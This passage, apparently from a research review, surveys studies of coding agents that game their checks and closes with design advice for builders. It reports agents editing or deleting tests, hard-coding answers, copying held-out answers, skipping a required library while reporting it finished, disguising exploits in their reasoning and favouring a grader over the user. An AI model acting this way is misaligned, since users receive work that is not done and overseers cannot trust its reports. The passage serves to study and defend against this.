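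Lack of ability doesn't explain the gaming well, though. Agents passed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks, and more capable models generally gamed the tests more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and prompts and exits may affect their successors differently.

### A passing demo without the library

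An agent can pass accurate tests that it hasn't altered and still not deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces. They asked the agents to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular, as a library that other developers could reuse. The instructions explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo.

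A suite of 222 browser tests checked the behaviour. Agents with access to the suite could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. A library of interface parts does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran against a demo application that the agent had to build.

Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues compared runs without access to the tests, runs with access and a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal, and runs with access and a looser prompt. They checked whether the demo used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the grid. A function failed this audit if the library lacked it, or if the demo used its own copy instead of the library's version. The table lists the three runs in each condition.

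| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Functions that failed the audit, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

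At least one function failed the audit in 7 of the 12 runs with access to the suite. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access but never ran the suite, and it produced a real library like those from the runs without access.

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two runs that had each passed all 222 tests. In the Claude run, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed, because the demo had never used the library's version.

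The test scores put these results in the wrong order for someone who needs a library. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line application file and no library, yet its closing message listed the library's components as finished. A run that scored 173 without access left plenty to fix, but it would have given the user a library.

Access to the tests didn't always do this. With the warning, all three Claude runs with access passed every test with a library that the demo really used. No run without access came close to that result. But Claude's three runs without access all included the file needed to publish the library and about ten test files of their own, and none of its six runs with access included either.

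This counts as gaming the check in the sense used here, because the agents passed the tests by a route that the request had ruled out. Ma and colleagues don't call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents didn't tamper with them. It is less clear whether the agents did this knowingly. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But closing messages that describe a missing library could also mean that the agent had lost track of what it had built.

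The evidence comes from 18 runs on one task, and the agent supplied the application under test, which made the shortcut easy. To score the runs without access, Ma and colleagues connected each library to their own demo. A harness that did the same while the agent worked would have exposed a missing library immediately.

### When the user keeps asking for a higher score

Some verifiers return a score instead of a pass, so the work has no obvious end. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Chasing the Public Score*, using 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. In each task, the agent trained a model to predict something, such as house prices. The agent's workspace contained a public evaluation set with its answers. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A private set that the agent never saw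 measured the model's real quality.

A small pilot on census data shows the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs, and all ten reached 100% on the public set but stayed near 81% on the private one.

In the main experiment, 13 models made three runs per task. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if, in any round, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut. A model judge made that decision, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92% of a sample, with most of its errors being missed cases. It flagged 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family fit the lower number.)

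GPT models exploited the answers in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%. The GPT models mostly copied the answers straight into their predictions, while the Claude models more often added them to the training data. Models that did better on the private set exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. SpecBench found the opposite for its gap, which is another reason to doubt that the gap mainly reflects gaming.

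Copying the public answers into the predictions is clearly cheating, but training on them may not be. The standard prompt did not forbid using the answers, and a data scientist might sensibly train a final model on all the available data. But the public score would then no longer measure the model's quality, and the user was still relying on it.

Chen and colleagues tested different prompt wordings on three tasks with four models, for 12 runs per wording. With the standard prompt, the models exploited the answers in all 12 runs. A reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test set reduced this to 9 runs, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 1. In one run with the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided it shouldn't train on the answers but then copied them into its submission, which got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.01.

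The drop from 12 runs to 1 is too large to be chance, even in such a small sample. As in ImpossibleBench, an instruction works much better when it names the shortcut than when it hints at it.

Pressure from the user had a less certain effect. By the fifth round, 3 of 12 runs had exploited the answers when the user asked politely, compared with 9 of 12 when the user demanded a jump in the score with rows of exclamation marks. When the user swore at the agent, 5 of 12 runs did so, though the drop from 9 may be chance. The polite messages also asked for a "clean" improvement, which may itself have discouraged shortcuts. The private results may matter more to a user, and they were by far the best with polite requests.

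### Training on checks that can be gamed

All the loops above leave the model itself unchanged. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning on test results, and a gap in the tests then shapes how the model behaves on later tasks.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard competition problems. The training verifier loaded the model's files into the same environment as the tests, so a program could force a pass. A stricter verifier, used only for auditing, called the program in isolation and compared its outputs itself.

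In one version of the experiment, the prompt described three ways to force a pass, and the instructions ranged from requesting these exploits to prohibiting them. For all four models, the pass rate on the training verifier rose while the pass rate on the strict verifier stayed near zero. Prohibiting the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. A ban worked much better in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but their agents were not being trained with rewards for breaking it.

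In the other version, the prompt didn't mention exploits. The models had only seen documents about how the test environment works, as they might when learning from public code. All four still gamed the check. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal this. When they forced a pass, the two Qwen models hid or disguised it in their reasoning about 30% of the time, and the Llama and Gemma models almost always did.

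These tasks were very hard for such small models, so the models rarely passed honestly and training had little to reward except gaming. A stronger model on easier tasks would have more honest passes to learn from. The result shows that training on gameable tests can teach a model to game them, but it doesn't show how much gaming a frontier model would learn.

Test gaming can also spread to other models without further training. Hu and colleagues gave other models examples of passing programs written by a trained model, then asked them to solve new problems. After ten examples from the trained Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This matters for any loop that stores past successes and shows them to the agent later, because a stored solution may have passed by gaming the tests.

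Training may also change the goal a model pursues. A model that aims to complete the user's task and one that aims to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, the reverse is true. The more differently the two copies behave, the more the model is following the grader.

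The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
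| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more over training, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

Training a model explicitly to game tests had a similar effect. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on overt gaming increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

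None of these was a released model, and safety training may reduce the effect. The early and late versions of o3 also differ in general ability, so the later one may have been better at working out what its beliefs implied. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a model treats a check as evidence about the task, because some models may treat passing it as the goal.

### How often current models game their checks

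The most recent public rates of reward hacking come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or evaluation to get a good result without completing the intended task. This definition covers fitted code and interference, but not an honest solution that falls short.

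iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across the tracker's 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

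Rates like these depend heavily on the opportunities to cheat that the scenarios offer. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also gives agents chances to cheat, in areas from mathematical research to office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on it, 11%, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, and the Grok model tested cheated 78% of the time. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step tasks with tools, no model exceeded 13.9%. A builder can use such figures to compare models within one benchmark, but none of them is a reliable estimate of the rate in a particular loop.

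The link between capability and gaming also seems to have weakened. In 2025 GPT-5 gamed more than half of the contradictory repository tasks, and in early 2026 the models that did best on the private set were also the most likely to exploit the public answers. On Gray Swan's tracker, some of the most capable models have the lowest rates of gaming. The benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, but the large differences between developers suggest that gaming depends on how they train their models and doesn't have to come with greater ability.

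A low cheating rate on CheatBench shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities planted by the benchmark's designers. Højmark and colleagues saw models, including GPT-5.5, recognise that a choice between the user's preference and the grader's was a test, and side with the user for that reason. A model that recognises planted opportunities to cheat may behave differently when it finds a real one.

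In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues for a target rate very close to zero because agents get many chances a day to game a check. If an agent had 20 chances a day and took each one independently at the rate measured on the tracker, it would game at least one check on about 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%, and on about 57% of days at 4.1%.

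## Designing the loop so that passing means the task is done

A builder usually can't retrain a model that games its checks, but can decide how the checks work and what the agent may do with them. This helps little if the tests are wrong, so the builder needs to audit the tests first.

### Auditing the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its o3 model had not solved these tasks consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, and the total share of flawed tasks may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

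Most of these flaws cause false failures. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue never mentions. The tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. For example, the tests for one SymPy task cover two bugs beyond the one in its description.

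When an agent can't pass a test by following the task description, it may still pass by gaming the test or by remembering the real fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning.

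OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while an agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%.

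Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for false passes directly. Developers use tasks like these for reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title). An attacking model read the issue, the tests and the start of the real fix, then wrote patches intended to pass without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same inputs, and counted a patch as wrong only if the results differed. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, lacked this comparison and reported wrong passes on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On three of the 14, the attacker had simply written the correct fix. The November revision gives these rates:

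| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the real fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The last column is the safer estimate, because a patch that differs only on other inputs might be a valid alternative.

False passes also turn up in real training data. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and were used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix on an input described in the issue, and a reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. One patch returned stored answers when it detected the random seeds used by the test.

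Flawed tests therefore do harm in both directions. In training, a correct patch can earn nothing while a wrong one earns the full reward.

Repairing tests is difficult. Of 105 model-written repair tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the real fix. When a model judge predicted that new tests would block a particular wrong patch, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code.

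The fix is to run every new test on a known correct solution, where it should pass, and on a known wrong one, where it should fail. Rajan's SWE-bench attacks and comparisons cost about $14 in model calls, but repairs take much more human work. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

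### Who writes the check

Letting the coding agent write its own tests is the simplest option, but the agent often writes them too late. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents edited tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all its surviving tests after the last necessary change to the code. Only 8.7% had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

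A test written after the code can check for what the code does instead of what the user wanted. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that models find far fewer bugs when they write tests from buggy code than from correct code, and sometimes treat the faulty behaviour as intended. The harness can prevent some of this with little overhead by requiring the test to fail on the old code first, as ExecCritic did.

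A separate test-writing agent requires an extra run per task and helps only if its tests are good. Showing it past human mistakes can improve them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, used contest problems with both correct and wrong human submissions. Test suites that models wrote from the problem alone often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions. When the model could also study the human solutions and errors, its suites caught 90.6%, though only about a third of them rejected every known wrong submission to their problem. A software project has no such collection, but its old bug reports are a reasonable substitute.

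### Who may change it, and what the agent sees

The agent should be able to run the acceptance tests but not edit them, and the final run should use a copy that the agent has never touched. These restrictions cause little trouble unless the task requires changing a test, in which case the agent can propose the change and a person can approve it. ImpossibleBench showed that an agent can still pass read-only tests by writing special cases into the code.

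Hiding the details of the tests from a model does not reliably prevent false passes, in which an incorrect patch passes the tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had models write patches and then revise them against model-written tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them failed a separate set of hidden tests. Revision produced 22 more passing patches, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. When the model saw only pass or fail, the rate of false passes was still high, and slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests.

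Hiding the tests completely does more harm. In the Angular experiment, Ma and colleagues found that agents without access to the browser tests wrote their own unit tests, but these did not exercise the interactive behaviour. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in the same project. Leaving the tests from earlier requests visible raised success by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Those tests helped the agents avoid breaking old features and showed them names that later work relied on.

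A sensible compromise is to show the agent the regression tests and some examples of the new behaviour, and to hold back a separate set of tests for acceptance. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that any test result used to revise a patch can no longer count as unseen validation. So if a held-out test fails, the builder can send the work to a person, or return the failure to the agent and use fresh tests for the next decision.

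The agent should also have no easy way to look up the answer. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, found that agents retrieved solution material in 4.3% of training attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Removing future commits from the project history and disabling network access prevent the obvious ways of finding a solution, although some tasks need the network.

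### What the agent may do when the check looks wrong

The agent needs a way to end the run and report a faulty test. Having this option greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench. The main drawback is that somebody has to read the reports, including those where the test was actually correct.

Some conflicts can be found before the agent starts. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), a model reads the task and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the specification and the tests can't both be satisfied, Lean can prove it. The model may have misread the task, so a person still has to decide whether the specification or the tests are wrong.

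### When the agent stops

Agents often keep working after their tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests. After the project's tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands. These accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent, another open-source harness. In mini-SWE-agent, it submitted the patch it already had in at least 80% of these runs.

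One simple rule is to stop when the tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but they could not rule out a larger one.

The effect of any such rule on the share of tasks solved is

$$\Delta Q = -r\,u\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and $\delta$ is the net share of those changes that would have turned a wrong patch into a right one. Stopping early cost 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent, mainly because the agent changed its patch after a pass in 40% of stopped runs in SWE-agent and 10% in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after a pass, so stopping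 it early helped. A builder can read $r$ and $u$ from ordinary logs, and needs hidden tests only for $\delta$.

### Who judges the result

The agent's own report is the weakest evidence that a task is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an evaluator that credits a claim without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. The alternatives are held-out tests, a search for edited test files, review by a second model, and review by a person. EvilGenie compares the first three.

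Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie from 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent got ten minutes and a folder with the problem, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases with their answers. The agent could read, edit and run everything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

Nine of the problems had unfair tests. Most accepted only one of several valid answers, and some broke the rules of the problem. The table gives the results for the other 145 problems, except the last row, which shows hard-coding on the nine unfair ones.

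| Outcome | Codex, GPT-5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic that isn't a general solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hard-coded answers, unfair tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

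A typical heuristic solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count such heuristics as reward hacking, since they could be an agent's best effort. Clear gaming was rare on the fair problems and common on the unfair ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the difference is another reason to audit the tests and give agents a way to give up.

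The three methods of detection had different weaknesses:

- Held-out tests flagged 14 solutions that had passed the visible tests. Seven were gaming and three were heuristics, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out.
- The search for edited files caught Gemini's one modification of the test script. It also flagged at least five runs in which Gemini had deleted the script after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up. This method can't detect hard-coded answers.
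- GPT-5, acting as a judge of the Codex and Claude solutions, raised one false alarm on the fair problems and missed none of the known cases. On the unfair problems it made two errors of each kind, most of them debatable.

The judge looks clearly best, but there were only about a dozen known cases. Human reviewers mostly examined solutions that some method had flagged, so gaming that every method missed would not count against any of them. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that model judges did substantially worse on the repository tasks in ImpossibleBench.

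Judging whole projects is harder still. When the Qwen team used agents as evaluators, some read the code without running it, tested functions but not the whole program, repaired the code before scoring it, or excused failing tests. When told to run tests, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 57.9% of the time. Better instructions raised this to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

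*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) recommends giving the judge a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit, to inform the judge's decision but not replace it. When a mistake would be serious, a person should also compare the result with the original request.

### Why extra held-out tests can miss the same error

Held-out tests added little in EvilGenie but revealed large gaps on SpecBench. This is partly because SpecBench's gap includes every kind of wrong pass, while EvilGenie used held-out tests to find gaming, which was rare.

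The held-out tests also differ. EvilGenie's are a random sample from the same pool as the visible tests, so a heuristic that works on one set will often work on the other. SpecBench's combine features, which exposes faults that no visible test could catch.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a wrong solution passes the visible tests and has a 10% chance of failing each held-out test. If the tests are independent, $n$ of them catch it with probability

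$$1-0.9^n$$

which is 88% for 20 tests and 99% for 44.

Real tests share blind spots, such as never including an empty list. Suppose half of all wrong solutions have a fault that no test in the pool can reach, and each test has a 20% chance of catching any given one of the rest. Each test then catches 10% of wrong solutions on average, but no number of tests can catch more than half of them.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe the same effect with a correlation $\rho$ between tests. As an approximation, $n$ correlated tests are worth only

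$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table compares these cases, with $\rho = 0.1$ in the third column.

| Held-out tests | Independent | Correlated | Half of the faults out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 49% |
| 44 | 99% | 58% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% | 50% |

The tests in LiveCodeBench, the benchmark that EvilGenie uses, miss some errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. EvilGenie may therefore count some wrong solutions as correct.

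It is better to add different kinds of held-out tests than more of the same kind. For a library, one such test could be a small application that uses several features together.

### Can one check last as agents improve?

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents become more capable, so developers have to keep improving the check along with the agent. Any check only approximates what the user wants, and training pushes the agent to exploit the difference. The Qwen team argues that most checks lack one of three qualities: scalability, faithfulness to the request, or resistance to gaming. Unit tests can run at scale and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of the request. Model judges can also run at scale and cover more, but a strong agent can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but too slow to use at scale.

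In the main experiment, a monitor penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix, during reinforcement learning. The team updated the monitor's list of patterns as new shortcuts appeared. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

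This is good evidence that monitoring helps, but weaker evidence for the general claim. The same monitor supplied the penalty and determined which passes were clean, so a pass that used a shortcut it didn't detect would count as clean. The team also compared the updated monitor only with no monitor, so without a comparison to a fixed monitor, we can't tell whether the updates were needed.

Rajan's audit is a more direct test because the tests stayed the same while the attacker changed. The share of tasks with a wrong patch that passed the tests rose from 22.4% with Sonnet 4 to 57.8% with Sonnet 5.5. This supports the claim, but the attacker had instructions to find wrong patches and could see part of the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the fix, its rate was 32.0%.

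Agents trying to solve a task exploit such weaknesses much less often. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but the audit confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, which is a lower bound. Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider range of models and found no significant trend in gaming over time, although newer Claude reasoning models gamed less.

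Some fixed checks have held up so far. Rajan had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, try to exploit the graders for 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters. It had up to an hour per task and failed on all of them. It was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. However, when Rajan corrupted correct outputs, 5 of 40 graders accepted some of the corrupted versions, including a table with every location missing. A later agent might find these weaknesses.

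The claim is therefore not always true, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone training a model on a check. If the loop leaves the model unchanged, the builder can keep the same check for longer, but should repeat the audit when switching to a new model.

### A checklist for builders

1. Run each test on a correct solution and on several wrong ones. Of the repair tests that gave a clear result in Rajan's audit, 62% failed on the real fix.
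2. Require a new test to fail on the old code for the right reason. Only 8.7% of the patches with edited tests had a record of a test going from fail to pass.
3. Make the acceptance tests read-only and run them on a clean copy. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models gamed the repository tests mostly by editing them.
4. Show the agent the regression tests, but hold back tests that combine features. Visible regression tests added 4 to 5 points in BOBA, while combined tests exposed SpecBench's large gaps.
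5. Let the agent stop and report a faulty test. In ImpossibleBench, this cut GPT-5's cheating on repository tasks from 54% to 9%.
6. Before adding an early-stopping rule, measure how often the agent changes its patch after a pass. The loss was 0.3 points in one harness and 2.8 in another.
7. Add a model judge, but test it on known cases from your own kind of task. GPT-5 did well on EvilGenie's short programs, while Rajan's judge was right about half the time on whether a repair test worked.
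8. Compare the loop with blind resampling at equal cost. For the smallest model in the placebo experiments, test feedback beat a single draft but lost to resampling.
9. Repeat the audit when the model changes. A stronger attacker more than doubled the share of tasks with a known false pass.
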